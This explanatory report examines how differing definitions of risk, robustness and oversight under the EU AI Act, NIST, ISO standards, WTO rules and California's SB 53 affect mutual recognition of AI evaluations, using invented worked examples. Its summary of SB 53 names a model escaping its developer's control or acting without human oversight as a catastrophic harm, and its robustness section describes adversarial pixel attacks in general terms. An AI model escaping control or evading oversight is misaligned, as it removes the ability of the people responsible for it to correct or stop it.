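# How differing definitions of risk, robustness, transparency and human oversight affect the mutual recognition of AI evaluations

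## What does it mean to accept another country's AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured assessment of an AI model or system, done to answer a stated question or check a stated requirement. It may be a measurement, such as the share of medical images that a program labels correctly, or a review of documents and working practices, such as a check that the staff who supervise a hiring tool can overrule it. Developers evaluate their own systems, and government institutes, private auditors and university groups evaluate them too. Many evaluations have no legal effect, but some determine whether a company may sell its product.

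Regulators call an evaluation with that legal role a conformity assessment, a procedure that shows whether a product, process or body meets specified requirements. Some of the requirements are in the law itself, but the technical detail is usually in standards. These are documents that set out rules or specifications agreed through a recognised organisation, and they are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. Sometimes the manufacturer carries out the assessment and signs a declaration. For riskier products, an independent body carries it out and issues a certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the assessors are competent. Toys and lifts have gone through this system for decades, and the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, extends it to AI.

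Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). A developer in Toronto or Seoul may therefore face two evaluations of the same system, one at home and one in Europe, under headings with the same names. A mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts the other's assessments, could make the second evaluation unnecessary. But these agreements differ greatly in what each side accepts.

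### Four things a country can accept

Suppose a company in country A makes a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions and wants to sell it to clinics in country B.

In the most limited form of acceptance, B accepts only the test result. A laboratory in A ran the program on 1,000 photographs and counted the right answers. B's regulator trusts the count and doesn't ask for the test to be repeated, but decides for itself whether the count is good enough.

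Accepting a certificate goes further, because a certificate contains both a count and the judgment of an assessor in A that the program met a requirement. If the requirement came from B's rules, B has delegated only the checking. But a certificate based on A's rules is useful to B only if B also approves of those rules.

B can also accept an assessment body in advance, for every product the body will examine. B's regulator looks at the body's staff, independence and procedures, then relies on its work. The older recognition agreements for goods have a mixed record, and many of them take this form, with the foreign body applying the importing country's rules.

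The largest concession B can make is to accept A's rule as equivalent, which means finding that it achieves the same regulatory aim as B's rule even though the two differ. A product that satisfies A's rule then counts as satisfying B's. B keeps its aim but no longer requires those products to meet the details of its own rule.

A regulator can think highly of a foreign laboratory but poorly of the law it applies, or the reverse. So a developer learns very little from hearing that two countries "recognise each other's AI evaluations" unless it also knows whether they accept each other's laboratories, each other's laws, or both.

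### From a word to a verdict

An AI evaluation reaches a verdict in five steps. A law or standard defines a term, such as "accuracy", then sets a requirement using that term, such as that the program must be accurate enough for its purpose. A test method specifies the data, the test conditions and how to combine the results. A pass mark defines which results are acceptable, and the evaluator compares the combined result with it to reach a verdict.

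In another version of the skin program example, A and B agree on nearly everything. Both define accuracy as the share of photographs the program labels correctly, require accuracy suited to clinical use, and set the pass mark at 90%. Of the 1,000 test photographs, 900 show lighter skin and 100 show darker skin. The program correctly labels 855 of the photographs of lighter skin (95%) and 70 of those of darker skin (70%).

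Country A pools the results for all the photographs, so the program passes with 925 out of 1,000, or 92.5%. Country B applies the pass mark to each group separately, so the program fails because it scores 70% on photographs of people with darker skin. The two countries use the same definition, requirement, pass mark and photographs, but they combine the results differently.

B could still use A's test result if the laboratory reported the two groups separately, but it could not use A's certificate. If B instead pooled the photographs as A does but set its pass mark at 95%, it could accept A's 92.5% result unchanged, and the program would still fail.

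Existing standards show gaps at several of these steps. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. The AI Act requires a similar-sounding quality management system, but according to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that requirement. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of how a company works, but it does not by itself show that the company meets the Act's requirement.

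The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, that also lacks a pass mark. According to the summary in *AI Risk Management*, from Germany's standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level. (Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name.) Two providers could therefore choose different limits and both conform. Leaving the level open makes sense because a tolerable risk in a spelling aid may be intolerable in an ambulance dispatch system, and ISO 14971, the long-established risk management standard for medical devices, leaves it open too. But a foreign regulator that accepts a certificate under such a standard also accepts a limit that the provider chose, and it would be wise to ask what the limit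 was.

A definition can also determine whether an evaluation is required at all. Under the AI Act, a system can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term in July 2026. Software that only assists users or improves performance is no longer automatically a safety component if its failure creates no danger to health or safety, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. A country with a broader definition would still expect an evaluation of such software, but its European maker might not have one.

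### What the trade rules ask of governments

The main international rules on accepting foreign assessments are in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which has bound all members of the World Trade Organization since 1995, long before the present AI laws. The agreement is meant to stop product rules and assessment procedures from becoming unnecessary obstacles to trade. It uses "technical regulation" for a mandatory product rule and "standard" only for voluntary documents.

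Article 2.7 requires a member to give "positive consideration" to treating another member's technical regulation as equivalent to its own, even where the two differ, if it is satisfied that the foreign regulation adequately serves the objectives of its own regulation. A government that has considered this in good faith may still refuse.

Article 6, which covers foreign assessments, is worded more strongly. Under Article 6.1, members must accept "whenever possible" the results of conformity assessment procedures in other member countries, even when those procedures differ from their own. The importing country must again be satisfied, this time that the foreign procedure gives an assurance of conformity equivalent to that of its own procedure. Members may first need to consult each other, in particular about the competence of the foreign assessors. *The World Trade Organization's Agreement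 on Technical Barriers to Trade*, published by ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, points out that the text names accreditation as one way to verify that competence. Members may also limit acceptance to results from bodies that the exporting government has designated, and Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

In the skin example, B could refuse A's certificate fairly easily, because a pooled score doesn't show that the program reaches 90% for each group. B would find it harder to justify ignoring group-by-group results from an accredited laboratory. Article 6 therefore helps a developer most where the two countries already agree on the requirement and the method, and helps little against a country that wants something different tested.

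Governments can act on Article 6 without a treaty. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement keeps an indicative list of approaches, which the WTO's handbook on the subject reprints (WTO, 2014). Besides mutual recognition agreements, the list includes voluntary arrangements between assessment bodies, reliance on accreditation, government designation of bodies, one-sided recognition of foreign results, and acceptance of the supplier's own declaration.

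The agreement covers products and the ways of making them but not services, a limit that matters more for AI than for toys. A classifier built into a medical scanner is plainly part of a product, but a model that clinics use over the internet may fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services. That agreement permits members to recognise foreign certifications of service suppliers but has no counterpart to the duty in Article 6.1.

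### What the AI Act lets in

The AI Act handles foreign evaluations through two articles that do quite different work.

Harmonised standards are European standards that the standards organisations write at the Commission's request to support EU law, and the EU's courts treat them as part of that law. If a provider follows one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity, and the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) limits it to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it.

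A company in Seoul that follows the cited standard gets the same benefit as one in Lyon. Following a Korean standard brings no such benefit, and following an international one does so only if the European organisations adopt it and the Commission cites it. Standing agreements with the international bodies allow the European organisations to adopt their standards, and the Commission says that European work relies preferentially on international standards where these fit the Act. Article 40 therefore eases trade by encouraging everyone to follow the same standard, without accepting any others.

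In the EU, the independent bodies that may certify products are called notified bodies, because a member state designates them and notifies the Commission. Under Article 39, as adopted in 2024, a body established outside the EU may do the same work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Of the four things above, the EU accepts the body. The body applies EU requirements, and the foreign country's own AI rules do not affect the verdict.

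Such an agreement would cover less than the article's wording suggests. As adopted, Article 43 of the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A hiring tool therefore normally has no certificate to recognise, only the provider's own file.

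The AI Act has no article under which the EU could declare a foreign AI law equivalent. The Digital Omnibus added an equivalence test, but it only compares EU laws with each other. Where EU legislation on a particular product already gives an equivalent level of protection, the Commission may limit the corresponding AI Act requirement, one requirement and one group of products at a time. This test would be a likely model if the EU ever judged foreign rules. It involves comparing levels of protection, which can't be done with a table of matching terms.

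### Where the rules and standards stand

Most of this system is not yet operating. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason was late standards, according to Cooley (2026). Another reason, given in the regulation's recitals, was that member states were slow to set up their conformity assessment frameworks. To speed this up, an assessment body can now apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, and certain existing notified bodies may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for designation.

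The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the two organisations decided, as an exceptional measure, to let a draft skip the final formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry, the round in which national members comment and vote. They save the comments for the next version and start work on it at once (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A foreign regulator that aligns its tests with a first edition may therefore see a second edition published soon afterwards.

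EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to be cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026), and the Commission cited it on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The other AI Act standards were still in development that month. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work and does not set a minimum score for robustness or accuracy tests.

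Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists draft standards on subjects including risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the conformity assessment framework itself. CEN and CENELEC also plan an overview of the key terms in all these standards, the nearest thing to a common glossary for the Act's standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the overview will be purely informative and bring no presumption of conformity, so it will have no legal force. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission had not yet requested standards by October 2026. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity either.

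Outsiders also struggle to see how the drafts are developed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A foreign government deciding whether a European evaluation is good enough for its own public has the same interest in knowing who chose a method or limit, and why.

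The timeline from European Parliament Research offers only weak evidence about recognition agreements specific to AI. It shows seven milestones between February 2025 and August 2028, none of which is an agreement with a country outside the EU, but a list of the Act's own deadlines might leave out a treaty. Talks of some kind may be coming. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. If the EU signed an agreement under Article 39 today, the foreign bodies would have one cited standard to work from, and only drafts for robustness, transparency and human oversight.

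## How do definitions of risk differ?

Most AI rules require a risk assessment, and a regulator who receives one from abroad needs to know what its author was estimating. Three definitions of risk are in wide use. One is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of 68 defined terms. Another is in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The third, which is broader, is in ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) for risks of every kind in every industry. ISO/IEC (2023) later added guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, which organisations should use together with ISO 31000, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.

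| | AI Act | NIST framework | ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity | Probability of an event, combined with the size of its consequences | "Effect of uncertainty on objectives" |
| Risk to whom | People, according to the draft standard that supports the Act | Individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment, the planet | The organisation whose objectives they are |
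| Risk of what | Harm | Consequences, good or bad | Any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The provider, subject to correction by authorities | The organisation, within the law | The organisation |

Suppose a hospital expects a rota-planning program to save 100 staff hours a month, but it could save anywhere from 50 to 150. Under ISO 31000, that spread is a risk, including the chance of saving more than planned. NIST's definition also covers it, since a consequence can be positive. Under the AI Act's definition, it is a risk only if the shortfall harms someone.

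The AI Act's wording comes from product safety law, while ISO's comes from the management of organisations. The EU's railway agency, ERA, uses both kinds of definition. Its glossary has two entries titled *Risk*. One gives the ISO definition, for work on safety culture. The other gives the definition from the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which is very close to the AI Act's, for work on mutual recognition and conformity assessment.

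NIST falls between the two traditions. It adapted its general definition from ISO 31000, then added a narrower one for negative impacts, which combines the magnitude of harm with its likelihood. An assessor who uses the narrower definition estimates nearly the same thing as an assessor under the AI Act, if both consider the same people and harms.

Both older texts are due to change. By February 2026, ISO had marked *Risk management* (2018) for revision, according to its catalogue entry. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice on the framework. Those deletions would not change the formula, but they could affect which harms an assessor looks for.

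### Whose losses count

Article 3 of the AI Act does not define "harm". The draft standard prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, largely sets out what counts. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. The scope clause excludes managing risks faced by organisations, so the assessment does not cover a provider's risk of lawsuits or bad press.

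American guidance for managers can instead focus on risk to the organisation. In October 2026 NIST opened a draft guide on technology risk, including AI, for public comment. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes how organisations can express risk in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare it with other business risks. A company could follow that guide carefully and still produce a file with almost nothing that an assessor using prEN 18228 could use.

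The European standards organisations adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard in 2024 (ISO/IEC (2024) is the European edition). Its "EN" prefix can mislead, because organisations that follow the standard choose their own risk criteria to suit their context, and the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, so it brings no presumption of conformity.

### Who decides how much is acceptable

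None of these texts gives a number for acceptable risk. NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST says the organisation should choose a reasonable one. It does advise stopping development and deployment in a few extreme cases, such as when severe harms are already occurring. One problem with NIST's definition is that people outside the organisation may also bear the risk. When a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, much of the loss falls on the applicant, who had no say in the bank's tolerance.

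prEN 18228, which also leaves the level to the provider, constrains how the provider sets it. Management needs a policy for establishing the acceptability criteria, and these must cover both each residual risk, meaning what remains after the provider has taken precautions, and all the residual risks together. The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which in the draft means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research.

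Risks to fundamental rights are harder to measure than risks of physical injury, because burns can be counted but there is no agreed unit for unfair treatment. The draft has an informative annex on fundamental rights, which gives guidance without adding requirements. Separate parts of the annex cover how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for interference with them.

The provider's limit on acceptable risk is not always final. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act also uses the concept of a "product presenting a risk", borrowed from the EU's market surveillance law. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or other public interests beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A national authority can therefore disagree with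 a provider's limit after the product is on sale. If country B accepts a certificate from country A, B should find out whether A's authorities have a comparable power, because without it the provider's limit may be the only one anyone has applied.

### "High-risk" is a list

In the definitions so far, risk is a quantity that someone estimates. In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that Article 3 does not define, and a system can fall into it without anyone first measuring its risk. A system usually does so because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

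During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to define "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability, duration and the people affected, according to the text held by Digital Policy Alert. The final Article 3 omits this definition, but Article 6, as adopted in 2024, still uses the term. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Classifying a listed system can therefore require judging how much risk it poses, using a term the Act doesn't define.

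*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, reports a common criticism of this approach, which is that a fixed list doesn't account for how much harm a system does in its actual setting. A well-tested recruitment program that makes few mistakes is on the list, while an app that tells skiers whether a slope is safe from avalanches probably isn't, even though a wrong answer could kill them.

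The list still has advantages. A company can read it before building anything, and two countries can compare their lists quickly. If the category depended on measured risk, a developer would have to complete an assessment to learn whether it needed one, and it would have an incentive to conclude that it didn't.

### Systemic and catastrophic risk

The EU regulates the "systemic risk" of the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and California regulates their "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, a law from September 2025. The EU and California define AI in almost the same words, following the OECD's definition, but the two kinds of risk only partly overlap.

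Under the AI Act, systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, but the Act does set a threshold for computing power. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though its provider may argue that it is an exception.

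SB 53 counts casualties and dollars. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

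- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

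The threshold of 50 people is more a political choice than a scientific one. An analysis by the California State Assembly in the summer of 2025 put it at more than 100, but by 11 September the Assembly was describing a bill that set it at 50. A company that had assessed its model against the summer draft would have needed to recheck its scenarios, even though neither the model nor the name of the risk had changed.

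The computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below California's, so its developer could have to assess systemic risk for the EU but have no obligations under SB 53. Assessments of a model above both thresholds may also differ. If thousands of employers used hiring software built on one model that rated older applicants slightly lower, that bias might qualify as a systemic risk in the EU, because it affects fundamental rights and spreads through many products. It can't be a catastrophic risk in California, because there is no single incident and the model does none of the things SB 53 lists.

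A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be useful in both places. But the verdict would still depend on limits the developer helped set, because SB 53 requires large developers to define and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law also allows California to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. This provision doesn't cover foreign rules or risk assessments.

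### One hiring tool, several verdicts

This example and its figures are invented. A large employer builds a program that screens job applications and wants to use it in Toronto, San Francisco and Paris. The employer tests the program on past applications from 10,000 qualified applicants, 8,000 of them under 50 and 2,000 aged 50 or over. Human recruiters had already judged these applications.

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Under 50 | 50 or over | All |
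|---|---|---|---|
| By human recruiters | 640 (8%) | 180 (9%) | 820 (8.2%) |
| By the program | 320 (4%) | 200 (10%) | 520 (5.2%) |

The program makes 300 fewer mistakes than the recruiters did, but it rejects 20 more qualified people in the older group. The employer expects to save €300,000 a year and estimates a 2% chance each year of losing an age discrimination case, which would cost €2 million.

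The finance department applies ISO 31000 with two objectives, to fill posts cheaply and to avoid lawsuits. The expected legal cost is 2% of €2 million, or €40,000. This is below the €100,000 the company has decided to tolerate and far less than the saving, so the department accepts the risk. The 200 older applicants affect this result only through the lawsuit they might bring. ISO 31000 would allow the company to count them directly by making fair treatment one of its objectives, but it leaves that decision to the company.

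A team using the NIST framework has to consider applicants as well as the employer. NIST recommends comparing a system with a human baseline and warns that harms may fall differently on different groups. The team can still reach either verdict, depending on the tolerance it sets. The program passes if it must be no worse than the recruiters overall (5.2% against 8.2%), but fails if it must be no worse for any age group (10% against 9% in one group).

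In Paris the program is high-risk regardless of the figures. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and the exemption doesn't apply because a program that scores applicants profiles them. The employer is the provider because it built the program for its own use, and it follows prEN 18228. The €300,000 and the €40,000 are excluded because neither describes a harm to applicants. Suppose the employer has set a limit of three percentage points on the difference in error rates between age groups. The actual difference is six points, so the risk is unacceptable and the employer must reduce it and test again. If retraining brings the error rates to 4.5% and 6%, the program meets the limit, but it is still legally high-risk and all the resulting duties still apply.

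SB 53 does not apply to the program in San Francisco, because the employer hasn't trained a frontier model and wrongful rejections are not the kind of harm the law covers. Other Californian employment laws may well apply. An assessor who reported "no catastrophic risk" would not have told applicants how likely they were to be wrongly rejected.

Much of this work can be reused. The NIST team and the assessor in Paris can both use the description of the program, the test applications and the error counts for each age group, and the finance department can use them to estimate its legal exposure. As with the skin program, Paris can reuse the results only if the employer kept separate counts for each group, and it would need to check that the applicants in the test resemble those who apply there. The comparison with human recruiters is also good evidence, but it doesn't show whether the program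 meets a limit on the difference between age groups. Severity ratings need to be checked again, because "moderate" in the finance department's file may mean moderate for the company. The euro figures and the acceptable limits can't be reused, and someone has to read each jurisdiction's list separately.

### Keeping the verdicts apart

Companies that follow several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Dhiman argues that such tables hide differences in what the frameworks mean by risk. A system may be high-risk under the AI Act but pose only a modest risk by a NIST-style measurement, or the reverse, so a common taxonomy must "preserve, not average" the frameworks' verdicts. The proposed taxonomy keeps a single set of evidence and records each framework's conclusion separately.

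The hiring tool supports the argument against averaging, because the average of its verdicts doesn't measure risk. On a scale from 1 for low risk to 3 for high risk, the AI Act's category gives 3. If the NIST team and the finance department each give 1, the average is about 1.7. That suggests fairly low risk, but the employer must still meet every high-risk duty in Paris. The average would also fall to 1 if the EU removed recruitment from its list, even though the program would treat applicants exactly as before.

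The AI Act uses a list to categorize systems, but it also requires a risk management system in which the provider estimates probability and severity, so it differs only partly from NIST's measurement-based framework. The employer in Paris therefore has two verdicts under the Act, "high-risk" and "unacceptable until fixed", and retraining changes only the second. A taxonomy that assigned the AI Act a single definition of risk would omit this distinction.

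Averaging also makes sense for measurements, as opposed to verdicts. If a laboratory in Toronto finds that the program wrongly rejects 50 of 500 older applicants and one in Paris finds 30 of 500, and the two groups are comparable, the best estimate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Keeping the 10% and 6% results separate because the laboratories use different frameworks would lose information.

Dhiman acknowledges that the taxonomy is conceptual and has not been tested in field studies. Its two worked examples, a program that prioritises medical scans and a credit-scoring system, contain no test results, so they show how a company would file its verdicts but not how often the verdicts conflict. When they do conflict, Dhiman holds that a favourable internal measurement never displaces a legal duty. This rule works for a company facing one binding law but is less helpful to two regulators whose binding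 laws set different limits. Each regulator would need to see the error counts and the limit behind the other's verdicts before relying on its file.

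## What does a robustness test prove under each standard?

A robustness test checks whether a system keeps performing when conditions get worse. To reuse a verdict of "robust", a foreign regulator needs the error counts and the limit, as with risk. It must also know how the laboratory changed the inputs, because a program that handles blurred photographs may still fail on photographs from a clinic's new camera.

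*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use. The operator of a video filter for children would rather block some harmless videos than show a harmful one, while a shop may tolerate false alarms from a theft detector if it catches most thieves. A test that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a drop in the performance that matters to either of them.

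Most of the changes that testers try fall into three groups:

- Natural noise is accidental damage to an input, such as blur, background speech or typing errors.
- Changed data comes from a different source, or in a different mix, than the data the developer worked with. Another hospital's patients are an example. Researchers call this distribution shift.
- In a deliberate attack, someone alters an input or the training data to cause a mistake. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and the alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

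Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that tested robustness in very different ways. Both studies used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to detect disease in images. The kidney cancer researchers ran six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis researchers ran no attacks, but trained their program on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since tampering is a plausible danger in digital pathology and a change of population is the likelier problem for the X-ray program. But the comparison only shows what the two teams chose to test, and a hospital might want the X-ray program tested against attacks too.

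### Where the rules put deliberate attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figures. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", in the text reproduced by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

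Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the two paragraphs as assigning unintentional problems to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. Machine learning researchers, however, use "robustness" for both. The division also conflicts with the definition of cybersecurity in the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

Some writing on Article 15 does not follow this division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when users or third parties try to subvert its safeguards, though a footnote limits the passage to adversarial robustness. AESIA's non-binding guide says that cybersecurity contributes to robustness by protecting against adversarial attacks. Two providers could file results from the same attack under different headings, so a foreign authority should look for the test itself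 rather than rely on the heading.

The international standards start from a broader definition of robustness. ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The draft of the third part, ISO/IEC (2025), describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, and the draft narrows the definition by having the organisation specify the disturbances its system should withstand. The draft counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, whereas Nolte and colleagues would put it under cybersecurity.

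American practice specifies less. As with risk, NIST's voluntary framework normally lets the developer set the limit for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues note that NIST also has a programme that develops robustness metrics and methods in areas such as language, vision and robotics.

European standards will cover attacks and accidents separately. The enquiry text of the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It has clauses on adversarial testing, the tester's assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation.

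The robustness standard is much further behind. In May 2025 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gave the number prEN 18229-2 to a draft on "Accuracy and robustness", and in December AESIA still expected that draft to become the basis for assessing both. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed the same number under "Transparency" and showed no part on robustness. DIN now lists separate parts for accuracy (part 4) and robustness (part 5), both with a start date of 4 August 2026. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard first, providers could gain a presumption of conformity for their defences against attackers but not for how their systems perform in conditions such as bad light.

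### One classifier, three readings

A simple formula makes the differences visible. Let P₀ be a system's score on undisturbed inputs and P_d its score under a disturbance d. The loss is P₀ − P_d. For a set D of disturbances, a cautious tester takes the largest loss:

L(D) = the maximum of (P₀ − P_d) over every d in D

The system counts as robust if L(D) is at most a limit t. Adding a disturbance to D can raise L(D) but never lower it, so a laboratory with a short list of disturbances will pass more systems. A tester could use the average loss instead, which makes sense for weather if someone knows how often it rains. It makes less sense for attacks, because the attacker decides how often they happen.

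The skin program again serves as the example, with invented figures. It labels 925 of 1,000 undisturbed photographs correctly, so P₀ is 92.5%. The limit is a loss of 5 percentage points, and each test below also uses 1,000 photographs.

| Reading of "robust" | Test it adds | Correct in that test | Largest loss so far, L(D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstands noise | Blur and dim light | 900 (90.0%) | 2.5 points | Pass |
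| Withstands noise and changed data | Another make of camera | 885 (88.5%) | 4.0 points | Pass |
| Withstands noise, changed data and attack | Pixel changes too small for a doctor to see | 410 (41.0%) | 51.5 points | Fail |

An assessor who followed Nolte and colleagues' reading of Article 15 would report that this program is robust but has a serious cybersecurity problem. One who followed the ISO/IEC draft and included attacks would report that it isn't robust, even if the two assessors agreed on every number in the table.

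The two passes also depend on the performance measure. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show cancer. With clear photographs, the program misses 10 cancers and raises 65 false alarms. With blurred ones, it misses 40 and raises 60 false alarms. Accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but the share of cancers found falls from 90% to 60%. A country that used the share of cancers found as its measure would fail the program on the noise test alone.

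"Changed data" can also mean a different mix of patients. The program scores 95% on lighter skin and 70% on darker skin. In a country where half the patients have darker skin, instead of a tenth as in the original test, its overall score would fall from 92.5% to 82.5% without any blur, new camera or attacker. The ISO/IEC draft treats such a change as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% male.

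A system can lose little accuracy in a robustness test and still be poor. A program that called every lesion harmless would get 900 of the 1,000 right and lose no accuracy under blur or attack, but it would miss every cancer. A robustness result therefore means little without the system's baseline accuracy and the kinds of error it makes.

The Act regulates the system, not just the model inside it. Article 15 allows a provider to achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans. If the skin program recognised blurred photographs and sent them to a dermatologist, the system could be robust even though the classifier still read them poorly. The ISO/IEC draft also allows this, and the tester would then measure how reliably the program identifies the photographs it should hand over.

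### How much a pass proves

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series divides methods for testing robustness into formal, statistical and empirical methods. Formal methods give a mathematical proof but need restrictive assumptions. Statistical methods measure the loss on a sample, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

A proof of robustness can be limited to small changes to a single input. AESIA gives the example of an image classifier that correctly recognises a car. A tester may be able to prove that it still does so when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees, but this local guarantee doesn't extend to other photographs. A global guarantee would hold for every possible input in a stated range. This is harder to specify, especially for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

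Testing a random sample supports a broader but weaker conclusion. If a program makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen blurred photographs, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such photographs is below 1%. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker searches for a photograph that works instead of picking one at random. If the program survives six attacks, the test shows only that those six didn't succeed with the effort the tester put in.

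The number of attempts also matters. AESIA's method has six steps: set the objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If the system isn't robust enough, the provider tries again and may redesign the experiments. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but a pass on the fifth version of an experiment is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, particularly if the provider used the same test data each time. The ISO/IEC draft reduces one form of this problem by requiring the organisation to set its threshold before the assessment.

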